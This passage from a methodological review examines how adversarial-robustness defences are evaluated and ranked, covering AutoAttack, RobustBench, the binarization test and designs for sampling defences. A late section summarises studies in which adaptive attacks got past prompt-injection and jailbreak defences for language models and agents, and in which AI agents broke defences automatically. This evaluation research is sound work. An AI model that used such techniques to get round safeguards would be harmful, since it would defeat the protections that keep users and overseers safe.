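AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses. *Auto-ART* describes "imbalanced gradients", where one term of the attack's loss dominates the others and misdirects the attack. It cites an attack designed for this problem that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models, but does not give the margins. The margins may be small, since Yao and colleagues' automated search found no gap of 3 points or more on any of seven adversarially trained models. For conventional defences, there is so far little evidence that AutoAttack misses failures as large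 as those it has exposed.

### Gains of one or two points

Many variants claim only a small improvement over an existing method, and routine testing is less reliable for these. A robust accuracy near 50%, measured on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, has a 95% sampling margin of about 1 point either way. Developers' own attacks also overestimate robustness by different amounts for different models, and these amounts can differ by more than that margin. Croce and Hein tested three models whose developers had claimed 58% (early stopping), 57.4% (pre-training) and 56.3% (extra unlabelled images). Using AutoAttack, they measured 53.42%, 54.92% and 56.03%, which reverses the order.

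Gao and colleagues' own method is a clear example of a gain that largely disappears under AutoAttack. The method weights each image and its adversarial version separately, without neglecting whole images as GAIRAT does. On ResNet-18, it beat ordinary adversarial training by 1.85 points under PGD but only 0.03 under AutoAttack. On a larger network, it gained 1.88 points under PGD but lost 0.08 under AutoAttack. The table for the larger network may contain a copying error, because it lists identical GAIRAT results for two different attacks, but the ResNet-18 result alone supports the same conclusion.

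Small gains do not always disappear under stronger attacks. Mosbach and colleagues trained the same networks with and without logit pairing, on either an equal mix of clean and adversarial images or adversarial images alone. The table shows how many points logit pairing added under PGD with default settings and under the strongest PGD they tried.

| Dataset | Adversarial share of training images | Gain, default PGD | Gain, strongest PGD |
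|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Half | +1.6 | +1.7 |
| MNIST | All | +1.4 | −2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Half | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | All | +3.0 | −0.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half | +1.2 | +4.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | All | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Each test used 1,000 images, so chance could account for differences of two or three points. Even so, the gain under default PGD was a poor predictor of the gain under a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, gains of 3.2 and 3.0 points under default PGD became 3.2 and −0.3 points under the stronger attack.

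Unequal tuning can also create an apparent gain. Adversarially trained models often become less robust late in training as they overfit, so the result depends on which saved version the developers test. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, ordinary adversarial training gave 46.73% accuracy under PGD at the end of training and 51.96% at its best point. A developer who compared the best version of a new method with the final version of the old one could report a gain of about 5 points even if the new method made no difference.

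The choice of model version and attack also affected the comparison between ordinary adversarial training and friendly adversarial training, which uses milder adversarial examples. When the final versions were tested with 20-step PGD, friendly training was 0.06 points better. When the best versions from training were tested using PGD with five random starts of 40 steps each, it was 5.14 points worse.

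Early stopping may also account for much of the apparent advantage of TRADES. In Croce and Hein's tests, TRADES kept 53.08% accuracy under attack, about 9 points more than Mądry and colleagues' method. But a model that Rice, Wong and Kolter trained in 2020 with ordinary adversarial training and early stopping kept 53.42%. The comparison is uncontrolled, because Croce and Hein tested the models as released and used a slightly smaller limit on changes to the input for the TRADES model. Still, the results give no reason to think that the new loss achieved more than early stopping.

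AutoAttack cannot correct for unequal tuning because it tests finished models, not the methods used to train them. To show that one method beats another by one or two points, researchers have to use the same network, tune both methods with equal effort, select checkpoints by the same rule and repeat the training with several seeds.

### Which variants can researchers skip?

Researchers can usually skip an adaptive attack on a variant that changes only the data, speed or duration of training and claims no more robustness than similar models. In Croce and Hein's results, the nine CIFAR-10 models of this kind lost between 0.27 and 4.72 points. A standard attack suite is enough to check such variants, and some researchers may reasonably test only a sample.

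A variant needs its own run of the standard suite if it changes the loss or the labels, gives images different weights, adds a penalty on the model's outputs, or makes adversarial examples in a new way. All the large failures described here involved at least one of these changes. Many variants with a new loss hold up well, though, so such changes are not enough to assume that a defence is broken. If training is unstable, as it can be with TRADES, researchers need to test several training runs.

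An expert should look more closely at a variant if it has a large reported lead without extra data or a larger network, or if standard attacks give very different results on it. Results from cross-entropy PGD and AutoAttack differed by almost 28 points on feature scattering, compared with less than 1 point on Mądry and colleagues' method. A gap that large shows that at least one attack is performing poorly, and the others may be too.

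The best variants to skip are those that claim only a gain of one or two points, provided that a standard suite confirms they are about as robust as the method they modify. Whether the gain is real matters to someone choosing a training method, but it rarely affects a break rate, because a point or two changes the verdict only for models close to the threshold.

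## Why robustness numbers from different sources cannot be ranked together

Attack papers concentrate on unusual defences, while leaderboards admit mostly conventional ones. RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard, bars models that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop inside the classifier. Attack researchers often study all three kinds of model.

If a defence makes gradients zero, attackers have to search without gradients, which works less well, or write an approximation for that particular defence. If the defence is random, averaging gradients over many runs doesn't always solve the problem, and if it contains an optimisation loop, gradients are very difficult to compute or take a lot of computation.

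Croce and colleagues argue that such defences, unless they come with a mathematical guarantee, often obstruct gradient attacks without making the model much more robust. They prefer reliable figures to an open competition in which some entries might be drastically overrated. They concede that this creates a "potential bias in our leaderboard" and say they will lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests appear.

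By contrast, the earlier RobustML project collected claims about defences but ran no attacks itself, relying on outsiders to submit evaluations. According to Croce and colleagues, too few people did so for RobustML to give a good picture of recent defences.

RobustBench's restrictions affect what a high rank means. Croce and colleagues found that the best entries were all variants of adversarial training, but this is partly because the rules exclude many alternatives. Ordinary classifiers trained without adversarial examples are allowed, but they have done worse. The best-known ones have robust accuracies of 52.84% (local linearisation), 38.50% (curvature regularisation) and 0.26% (Jacobian regularisation). The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that adversarial training beats other conventional methods, but it provides little evidence about unusual defences.

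### The CIFAR-10 board

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 board for changes of up to 8/255 lists 98 defended models, the newest from 2024, and one undefended model for reference. The top model, a large adversarially trained network, has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and its developers added 300 million computer-generated images to its training data. The model that led in 2021, with 66.56%, now ranks eleventh. Each of the top ten models either was trained on at least 20 million generated images or adds a component to a network that was.

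Only 15 of the 98 models on the leaderboard (15%) have a robust accuracy below half their clean accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested. They used a different criterion, and only two of their thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all and the replacement for softmax loss, are on the leaderboard.

The board can also list only the stronger version of a defence. Croce and Hein measured 43.48% robust accuracy for the softmax replacement with adversarial training and 0% without it, but the board lists only the adversarially trained version. They also tested two models each for curvature regularisation and bilateral adversarial training, and in both cases only the more robust model is on the board.

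The way models reach the board probably matters too. Croce and Hein sought out models for their 2020 study, and 25 of those are now on the board. Twelve of the 25 have robust accuracy below half their clean accuracy, compared with three of the other 73. Developers whose models score badly have little reason to submit them, and the board doesn't show how many chose not to. Newer models may also be better, since developers have been able to test them with AutoAttack since 2020, and a few research groups supplied many of the entries.

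### True robust accuracy plus slack

Different selections would matter less if each number measured robustness equally well. In practice, a measured robust accuracy is the true value plus some slack, the share of test images that have an adversarial example the attacker failed to find. For a model $m$ and a set of attacks $a$,

$$\hat r_a(m)=r(m)+s_a(m),\qquad s_a(m)\ge 0$$

where $\hat r_a(m)$ is the measured robust accuracy, $r(m)$ is the true value on the same test images, and $s_a(m)$ is the slack. If researchers add an attack and keep all earlier successes, the slack can shrink or stay the same, but it cannot grow.

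The slack in a reported figure, or how far it exceeds the model's true robust accuracy, is usually unknown, but later work can put limits on it. If a new attack lowers a model's figure by 10 points, the old figure had at least 10 points of slack. A proof can set a maximum. One model on the leaderboard has 32.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and its developers proved that the true figure is at least 32.24%, so the slack is at most 0.40 points. Such tight proofs are rare, and this model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

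When someone compares two models using figures from different sources, the apparent gap has two parts:

$$\hat r_a(m_1)-\hat r_b(m_2)=\big[r(m_1)-r(m_2)\big]+\big[s_a(m_1)-s_b(m_2)\big]$$

The ranking is wrong if the less robust model's accuracy is overestimated by more than the other's, and the difference between the two overestimates exceeds the true gap. Suppose one defence has a true robust accuracy of 45% and a measured one of 46%, while another has a true robust accuracy of 40% and a measured one of 50%. The weaker defence ranks first because its overestimate is 9 points larger, and the true gap is only 5 points.

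Reported accuracy under attack overstates robustness by different amounts because researchers do not search equally hard for successful attacks. Developers often test their own defences too weakly, and a leaderboard runs much the same attacks on every entry. Attack researchers may spend weeks on one defence, but even their figures can overstate its robustness. Tramèr and colleagues state that they aimed only to show that stronger attacks could lower each model's accuracy below what its developers had claimed, not to reduce it to 0% in every case.

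Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model is among the most frequently attacked. When Croce and colleagues wrote, the best three attacks on its public leaderboard were within 0.07 percentage points of one another, which suggests that known methods cannot lower its accuracy much further. A new defence that only its developers have tested may still lose tens of points to stronger attacks, so it can look better simply because fewer people have attacked it.

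### How k-winners-take-all lost its lead

The k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, is a real example of such a reversal. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031. Croce and Hein list 47.04% as the reported figure for Mądry and colleagues' method, slightly above the 46% in the original paper. That model's limit was 8/255, or about 0.0314, so the small difference in limits favours k-winners-take-all.

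| Source of the figures | k-winners-take-all | Mądry and colleagues' method | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' claims | 52.4% | 47.04% | k-winners-take-all by 5.4 points |
| AutoAttack | 18.50% | 44.04% | Mądry and colleagues by 25.5 points |
| Lowest figure on the board | 7.40% | 44.04% | Mądry and colleagues by 36.6 points |

A reader who took the figure for k-winners-take-all from its developers (52.4%) and the other model's from the leaderboard (44.04%) would conclude that k-winners-take-all is more than 8 points ahead, although it is far behind when both models are compared by their lowest known figures.

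The robust accuracy claimed for k-winners-take-all was at least 45 percentage points too high, compared with at least 3 for Mądry and colleagues' method. AutoAttack's figure for k-winners-take-all was still at least 11.1 points too high, so the same attack can overestimate robustness by very different amounts on different models.

Croce and colleagues found that AutoAttack was still overestimating the model's robustness because its random search had lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than its gradient attacks had, a sign of gradient masking. They ran the random search from 30 starting points instead of one, which lowered the model's accuracy to 7.40%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever random search lowers accuracy by over 0.2 points more than the gradient attacks do.

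Tramèr and colleagues reached an even lower figure, 0.16%, but for a different version of the defence. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at 8/255, for which the developers had claimed 50.0%. The table's figures, 52.4% and 18.50%, are for a larger network, DenseNet-121, so the 0.16% is not a further drop for the same model.

The two models behind the reversal in the table also differ in more than their defenses, since Mądry and colleagues' method was tested on a WideResNet, a different type of network. Tramèr and colleagues' result is more direct evidence about k-winners-take-all itself, which they concluded makes adversarial training worse.

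### The "best known" column

AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robust accuracy, so RobustBench also lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has reported for each model and ranks models by that figure. That figure is lower than AutoAttack's for 16 of the 98 defended models.

Eleven of the 16 are adversarially trained models from three papers whose developers had added one more attack to AutoAttack. The extra attack lowered the figures by only 0.01 to 0.13 points. The other five gaps range from 0.37 to 11.1 points, and all five models have an added mechanism or an unusual design. One is k-winners-take-all and another mixes the outputs of two networks. The remaining three add a mechanism to a model that is also on the board without it:

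| Added mechanism | Robust accuracy without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a model from 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Three models seemed to gain between 1.0 and 4.7 points of robustness under AutoAttack from an addition to the network. The addition was either MeanSparse, which removes small variations in a trained network's internal features, or a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. By the lowest known figures, the three models are instead 0.6 to 2.4 points less robust than the models without the addition. They would rank first, third and fifth by AutoAttack alone, but they actually rank second, seventh and sixteenth.

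AutoAttack's warning would not have flagged all of these cases. The board marks the k-winners-take-all and neural ODE results as potentially unreliable, but not those for the two MeanSparse models.

These cases support the view that a standard suite overestimates the robustness of unusual defences more than that of conventional ones, but the sample is small, and researchers may have tried harder attacks mainly where they suspected a problem. For the other 82 models, the two columns are identical. This could be because stronger attacks failed or because nobody tried any, and readers cannot tell which from the columns alone.

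The rules bar DiffPure because it is random, but if it were allowed, its rank would depend on which published figure was used. The 74.38% from its developers' gradient method would put it first, while Lee and Kim's figures of 63.60% and 46.84% would put it 19th and 78th.

### What else has to match

Equally thorough attacks alone do not make two robust accuracy figures comparable, because the figures also depend on the test and on how developers trained the model. The examples below, the first two from Croce and Hein and the others from RobustBench, show how much one such difference can matter.

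| Difference | Models compared | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on changes | JEM at 4/255 and at 8/255 | 47.97% and 9.92% |
| Dataset | Pre-training on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 | 54.92% and 28.42% |
| Network | One 2021 method on a small ResNet and on a very large WideResNet | 56.66% and 64.58% |
| Extra images | One 2020 method without and with extra images | 57.14% and 65.87% |

These gaps range from 8 to 38 points, while many papers claim improvements of only one or two. A new method tested on a large network with extra data can therefore score higher than an older one even if the new method contributes nothing. The last two examples keep the training method largely the same and still produce gaps of around 8 points each.

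RobustBench reports each model's network and whether its developers used extra data, so readers can look for similar entries. But the extra-data column does not count computer-generated images. RobustBench lists the leading model as having no extra data, even though its developers used 300 million generated images, 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

Some developers on the leaderboard had aims besides the highest robust accuracy, such as compressing their models or training them quickly. Croce and colleagues warn that such aims strongly affect the results and that readers should take them into account.

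Verdicts on whether a model is broken cannot be used to rank models either. Under the half-of-clean rule, the model with the 32.64% result passes because its clean accuracy is so low, while the model from "free" adversarial training counts as broken at 41.47%, even though it is more robust.

### Disagreements about the standard test

Lorenz and colleagues (2021) object to the board's settings themselves in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* They argue that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are unrealistically strong. They report that even simple detectors and human observers spot nearly all the altered images, and that other attacks succeed about as often but are much harder to detect. They also argue that results on CIFAR-10's tiny images do not carry over to larger ones, where gradient attacks seem even easier to detect.

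If people can see changes within the 8/255 limit, that limit does not represent an attacker who must stay unnoticed. This is a serious objection to using the ranking as a guide to practical security. Croce and colleagues concede a related point, that a good result on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in use.

The success of simple detectors is less persuasive. AutoAttack is not designed to avoid detection, so a detector that catches its images may still miss images from an attacker who is trying to avoid detection. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors in their study by designing attacks that took the detectors into account. Lorenz and colleagues' results are a reason to test other limits and larger images, but not to assume that a detector would solve the problem.

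Researchers who reject the standard test, AutoAttack, produce figures that cannot be compared with those on the leaderboard. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, instead measures robustness with PGD and a simpler one-step gradient attack. It repeats Lorenz and colleagues' criticism and adds a practical reason for its choice. Nearly all models that lacked adversarial robustness scored below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, which made them hard to tell apart.

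If two models score below 10% under AutoAttack, their true robust accuracies are also below 10%. By the slack formula, any larger gap between them under weaker attacks with the same limit and images must come mostly from slack. Testing with the weaker attacks may still measure resistance to simple attacks, which can matter for ordinary models, but it doesn't measure resistance to the strongest permitted change.

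*Beyond Accuracy* compares results under simpler attacks with results under AutoAttack. Two of its training setups improved robustness only under the simpler attacks. The differences were not statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that the tests give different results, but they show why readers need to know which test produced a figure.

### One attack name, different results

Researchers who name the same attack may have run versions of different strength. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks to find out which attacks work best. Attack papers had answered that question using different models, code and amounts of computation.

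Attack papers also measure success in different ways. Some report the share of images on which an attack succeeds within a fixed limit on the size of the change, and others report the median size of the change needed to fool the model. The median is the limit at which the attack succeeds on half the images, but it does not give the success rate at other limits, such as 8/255.

To compare computation fairly, Cinà and colleagues counted every time an attack ran the model or computed a gradient, and stopped the attack when the count reached a maximum. They counted these operations instead of steps because one attack may need two of them per step, while another may restart many times or tune its own settings along the way. They also kept the best adversarial example each attack found, because many implementations return only the last one.

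They then measured robust accuracy across a range of limits on the size of the change. Plotting accuracy against the limit gives a curve, and a stronger attack gives a lower one. They combined the best results from all the attacks into a reference curve and scored each attack by its "optimality":

$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^{*}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the model's clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest limit at which the combined attacks reduce accuracy to zero. $A$ is the area under the attack's curve up to that limit, and $A^{*}$ is the area under the reference curve. An attack that matches the combined result on every image scores 1, and one that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0. The difference $A-A^{*}$ is the extra accuracy that the attack leaves the model, summed over all limits up to $\varepsilon_0$.

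In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compare two versions of APGD, the form of PGD used in AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the version in the AdvLib software library had an optimality of 90.9%, while the version in the ART library had 26%. They attribute differences like this to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. They also found five programming errors in the attacks they tested, and some attacks crashed under certain conditions.

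These percentages are optimality scores, not robust accuracies. The score covers many limits and depends on the model, so an optimality of 26% does not mean that a paper using ART's version overestimated robustness by 74 points. But the gap is large enough that "tested with APGD" does not adequately describe a test. Anyone comparing two papers also needs to know the library, its version and the settings.

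AttackBench can understate how much an attack overestimates robustness, because its reference curve comes only from the attacks in the study. An attack can score 100% and still miss adversarial examples that the other attacks also missed. All 20 attacks rely on gradients, so they might all overestimate the robustness of a model that masks its gradients. The benchmark is therefore more useful for choosing an attack on a conventional model than for evaluating an unusual defence.

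### Language-model defences

Research on language models has the same problems. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety rules. They chose defences that covered many techniques. Their attacks got past all twelve, with success rates above 90% for most. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

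The researchers had no common test for the twelve defences, so they followed each original paper's procedure and added some benchmarks. They also picked the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. They warn that the numbers are "not necessarily comparable across defenses". The results support the claim that developers' tests were too weak, but they are not a reliable basis for ranking the twelve or estimating how many language-model defences fail.

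*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a more uniform test to evaluate ten defences against prompt injection in agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or banking software. Two of the defences change the prompt, four filter what the agent reads, and four work at the system level, mostly by restricting what the agent may do. The paper compared a fixed attack with one that adapts to the agent and its defence, and gave the adaptive attack the same small budget each time.

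Fixed tests often made defences look too good. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the fixed attack never succeeded against a filter called PIGuard, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 28.0% of cases. Some defences, mainly system-level ones, still protected the agent. The success rate against one of them, Progent, was only 7.7% with the same model.

Some of this protection made the agents less useful. DRIFT, another system-level defence, lowered the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completed by 18 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and by 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL protected best overall but lowered task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7 points. *AutoDojo* has six authors, four of whom also helped develop ROPE, so an independent test of ROPE would be especially useful.

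The choice of model can also make a defence look effective. Without any defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases, so every defence added to that model looked good in the fixed test. A fair comparison needs the same model, tasks and attacks, and should report the success rate without a defence.

A measured attack success rate is a lower bound, because a better attacker might succeed more often. The gap between the measured rate and what the best attacker could achieve can differ between defences even when each faces the same attack budget. *AutoDojo*'s attack was the strongest of those compared against most defences, but an earlier attack did better against DRIFT and another tied with it against ROPE. A ranking based on a single attack could therefore change if researchers used the highest success rate measured against each defence.

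## Choosing defences and reporting results so that the numbers can be compared

Readers can compare two break rates only if they know which defences each one describes. That depends on how researchers choose what to test, which they can do in four main ways. They can do a full count, testing every defence within a stated scope, such as one conference. They can draw a random sample from a list of all the defences they want to describe. They can take a stratified sample by sorting that list into kinds and drawing at random from each. Or they can hand-pick defences that illustrate different ideas.

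The table compares these designs for an invented population of 150 conventional and 50 unusual defences, in which 15% of the conventional and 85% of the unusual ones would break. The times assume the pace of Tramèr and colleagues, who attacked thirteen defences in two months. The 95% margins are rough.

| Design | What it can estimate | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full count of all 200 | The exact break rate for these 200 | About 31 months |
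| Random sample of 40 | The break rate to within about 15 points | A complete list and about 6 months |
| Stratified sample, 20 of each kind | The break rate to within about 12 points, and a separate rate for each kind | A complete list sorted into kinds and about 6 months |
| Hand-picked set of 13 | Which ideas can fail and how, but no break rate for the 200 | 2 months |

A full count is practical if the scope is narrow, as it was for the ICLR 2018 study, but the result then applies only to that scope. Both kinds of random sample need a list of the whole population, but researchers have to study only the entries they draw. For example, Carlini and colleagues narrowed the literature to 1,652 papers that might be about defences. Another team could draw papers from that list at random and discard any that do not propose a defence. The list may miss some defences, because a text classifier and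 a language model produced it.

A hand-picked set is the right choice for questions other than how many defences break. One counterexample is enough to show that a mechanism can fail. Variety also matters more than representativeness when trying a new attack on many mechanisms or teaching others how evaluations go wrong. A random sample of thirteen from the 200 would include only about three unusual defences on average and miss most of the unusual mechanisms. A varied set therefore suited Tramèr and colleagues, who were studying how evaluations fail.

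### Reweighting a stratified sample

Suppose researchers draw the stratified sample and break 3 of the 20 conventional defences and 17 of the 20 unusual ones. The raw break rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. But half the sample is unusual, compared with a quarter of the population. To correct for this, the researchers weight each kind's break rate by its share of the population:

$$\frac{150}{200}\times\frac{3}{20}+\frac{50}{200}\times\frac{17}{20}=0.1125+0.2125=0.325$$

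The weighted rate is 32.5%. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another, uses the same weights:

$$\sqrt{0.75^2\times\frac{0.15\times0.85}{20}+0.25^2\times\frac{0.85\times0.15}{20}}\approx0.063$$

A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 20% to 45%, which excludes the raw rate of 50%. The calculation assumes that sampling errors follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation with only three breaks in one group. Combining Wilson intervals, which suit small samples better, gives about 23% to 48%.

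The conventional defences account for 90% of the squared standard error, because each one tested represents 7.5 defences and each unusual one only 2.5. Testing more conventional defences is therefore the best way to narrow the interval, and it may also be the quickest. If a conventional defence takes one day to test and an unusual one takes nine, testing 20 of each takes 200 days. Testing 100 conventional and 11 unusual ones takes 199 days and, at the same break rates, reduces the margin from 12 points to about 7. Researchers who skip conventional defences to save time are omitting the tests that would most improve their estimate of the overall rate.

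Weighting corrects only for the mix of defence kinds. If the researchers had picked the 20 conventional defences because their claims looked suspicious, both the 15% and the weighted rate would probably be too high.

### If the sorting is wrong

If someone puts ten unusual defences in the conventional group by mistake, the estimate of the overall rate remains unbiased as long as the researchers still draw at random from each group and weight each group by the number of defences actually placed in it. The interval is usually wider because the groups are less distinct, and the separate rates no longer describe purely conventional and unusual defences.

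Mistakes in the group sizes are more serious. If the researchers guessed sizes of 150 and 50 but the true sizes are 120 and 80, the weighted rate should be 43%. If the true sizes are 170 and 30, it should be 25.5%. Every ten defences that move from one group to the other change the rate by 3.5 percentage points.

Re-sorting the defences after the attacks can also bias the estimate. Suppose the researchers decide that the three conventional defences they broke were actually unusual, because they turned out to mask gradients. The sample then has no breaks among 17 conventional defences and 20 among 23 unusual ones. With the old weights, the estimate falls from 32.5% to 21.7%, although no test result has changed. To avoid this, researchers should keep each defence in the group from which they drew it, even if they later conclude that it belonged in the other.

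### Checking that the attack was strong enough

These calculations count every surviving defence as unbroken, including any that survived only because the attack was weak. Trying many attacks does not reliably prevent this error. Earlier tests of PAD-SMA, a defence for malware detectors, used 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on the size of the changes, and none succeeded more than 16.55% of the time. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) introduced an attack designed for binary inputs, which succeeded 94.56% of the time. Gradient attacks usually work with continuous values, and rounding their results to ones and zeros can make them much weaker. The 15 attacks may therefore have failed for the same reason, in which case their results were not independent evidence.

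Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct check, the binarization test. They plant an adversarial example in a modified copy of the defended model and see whether the attack can find one. For a typical defence, the test works as follows:

1. Take a test image and make 999 random variants inside the permitted limit, plus one variant exactly at the limit.
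2. Run all of these images through the defended network without its last layer, and record the features it computes.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes. The original image and the 999 inner variants belong to one class, and the variant at the limit belongs to the other. If the new layer cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the developers' attack on this two-class model, starting from the original image. The variant at the limit is a permitted change that alters the label, so the attack has at least one adversarial example to find.
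5. Repeat this for many images. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds.

Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and set the pass mark at 0.95. They kept everything before the last layer the same, so anything there that obstructs gradients in the original model should also obstruct them in the copy. They also rescaled the new last layer so that its outputs cover the same range as the original's, because very large or small outputs can defeat a weak attack.

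The test must also be difficult enough. To check this, researchers run a second attack that only tries random permitted changes. If this random attack succeeds nearly as often as the attack under test, a pass is weak evidence that the attack under test works well. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack under test almost always succeeds. If it doesn't reach that level on any version, it fails. If it does, the researchers compare its score with that of the random attack.

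A defence with a detector needs two tests. In the regular test, the planted example is one the detector accepts. An attack could pass this test while ignoring the detector, because a detector tuned for the original task may reject very little in the new one. The inverted test therefore requires the attack to find an adversarial example that the detector rejects. An attack that passes both tests must be responding to the detector.

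### Results of the binarization test

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven evaluations failed. Two of the defences involved had never been broken, so the researchers looked for the faults in those two evaluations.

One of the two used a training method called teacher-guided curriculum learning, and its developers' attack scored only 0.04. Their code let some of the model's internal statistics change during the attack, so the model did not behave as it would in use. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed these statistics and increased the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The score rose to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

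The other was a detector whose developers had attacked only the classifier. Their attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack that also imitated the features of normal images scored 0.99 and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The binarization test missed two flawed evaluations. One was of EMPIR, the ensemble of models with different numerical precision. The attack itself worked, but the developers had aimed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test cannot catch this mistake because its two-class model always classifies the original image correctly.

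The binarization test also missed the other weak evaluation, that of feature scattering, the variant of adversarial training that lost more than 20 points under AutoAttack. Random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the images, even with 9,999 inner variants instead of 999, so the test was too easy to reveal a weak attack. Passing it therefore doesn't replace running a standard suite on a conventional defence.

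An attack can also fail the test and still break a defence. For four of the thirteen defences, even the improved attack that broke the defence scored below 0.95. A successful attack needs no further proof, since anyone can check its adversarial examples. A low score matters mainly when the attack fails to break the defence, although it can also suggest that a better attack would lower a broken defence's accuracy further.

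Zimmermann and colleagues tested the evaluations of thirteen defences, and eleven failed. Eleven of the thirteen defences had already been broken, and better attacks lowered the robust accuracy of all thirteen by at least 12%. This choice of defences suited a study of whether the test detects evaluations known to be weak, but the failure rate does not estimate how many published evaluations are inadequate. The study also provides little evidence about how often the test would reject a good evaluation of a robust defence.

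Passing the test shows only that the attack can find a planted example in a modified model. The original model may have adversarial examples that are harder to find, so the test cannot measure how much a robustness figure overstates the model's true robustness. The test also has to be adapted for models without an ordinary last layer, which may be difficult or impossible for classifiers based on generative models. The results in the paper took about 2,500 hours of GPU time, an average of roughly 190 hours per defence.

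### Failed attacks and untested defences

At present, a critic usually has to break a defence to refute it. Zimmermann and colleagues contrast this with mathematics, where an error in a proof is enough to reject it, even if the theorem might be true. They argue that researchers should start by assuming a defence is not robust, and so treat it as unproven when its evaluation is flawed.

Studies that attack many defences could apply this idea by recording three outcomes instead of two. A defence may break, it may survive an attack that passed a strength check, or it may survive only attacks that failed the check, in which case it may still be breakable. In the reweighting example, suppose that 5 of the 17 surviving conventional defences had faced only inadequate attacks. If all five were breakable, the conventional break rate would be 8 out of 20, and the weighted rate would rise from 32.5%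 to 51.25%. Readers can make this calculation only if the study reports unsuccessful attacks and describes how strong they were.

Journals and conferences could make such reports easier to publish, but a public register might be enough. RobustML was similar, but Croce and colleagues report that it received too few outside evaluations. It required no standard attack, so a defence went untested if no outsider was interested in it. More volunteers might not have closed these gaps, because they could all have chosen the most interesting defences.

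RobustBench solved part of this problem by running AutoAttack on every entry it could. Its maintainers also provide a form for submitting results from stronger attacks, and run further attacks when AutoAttack gives a warning. But outsiders seem to have contributed little to the CIFAR-10 board. Of its 16 figures lower than AutoAttack's, developers supplied 11 and the maintainers one, so at most four came from outsiders.

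These numbers exclude outside attacks that failed to lower a figure. A leaderboard could include those attacks by listing the date, method and effort of every adaptive attack, successful or not. It could also pay researchers to attack entries chosen at random. Random selection would produce fewer dramatic failures per attack than letting researchers choose their targets, but it would let researchers estimate how much AutoAttack overstates robustness across the whole leaderboard.

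Attack papers should also list the eligible defences they did not test, with a reason for each. "No code", "code did not run", "too similar to another defence" and "no time" have different implications for the break rate. With this list, another team could test a random sample of the omitted defences and see whether they break as often as those the paper tested.

### Automation

Automated attacks that take little effort could remove one reason for testing only some defences, and agents are improving. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published in July 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the defences in their original code, compared with 21% for the best agent in the preprint. All the agents together broke 37%, though these figures are now out of date.

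Researchers can also use automation to apply the same procedure to defences that need different attacks. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for language-model agents, adapted three published automated attacks, including the one from *AutoDojo*. It optimised an attack separately against each defence, then kept that attack fixed for the final test. This is fairer than giving every defence an identical attack, as long as each optimisation gets the same budget.

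Automated studies introduce another kind of selection, because they can test only code that runs. In *AutoAdvExBench*, this selection occurred twice, first when the researchers set up the defences and again when the agents tried to run them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 defences, which is 22% of the 51 implementations in original code but 35% of the 31 that it got to run. In the lower figure, defences count as unbroken even if the agent never properly attacked them.

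This selection may favour conventional defences. The agents often struggled with defences that modify the input in complicated ways. They also abandoned some randomised defences because the outputs did not match exactly between runs, even though the agent's code was correct. If such failures are common, automated studies will test too few unusual defences, and their break rates may be too low, whereas those of hand-picked studies are too high. This evidence comes from early-2025 agents, and newer ones may handle such defences better.

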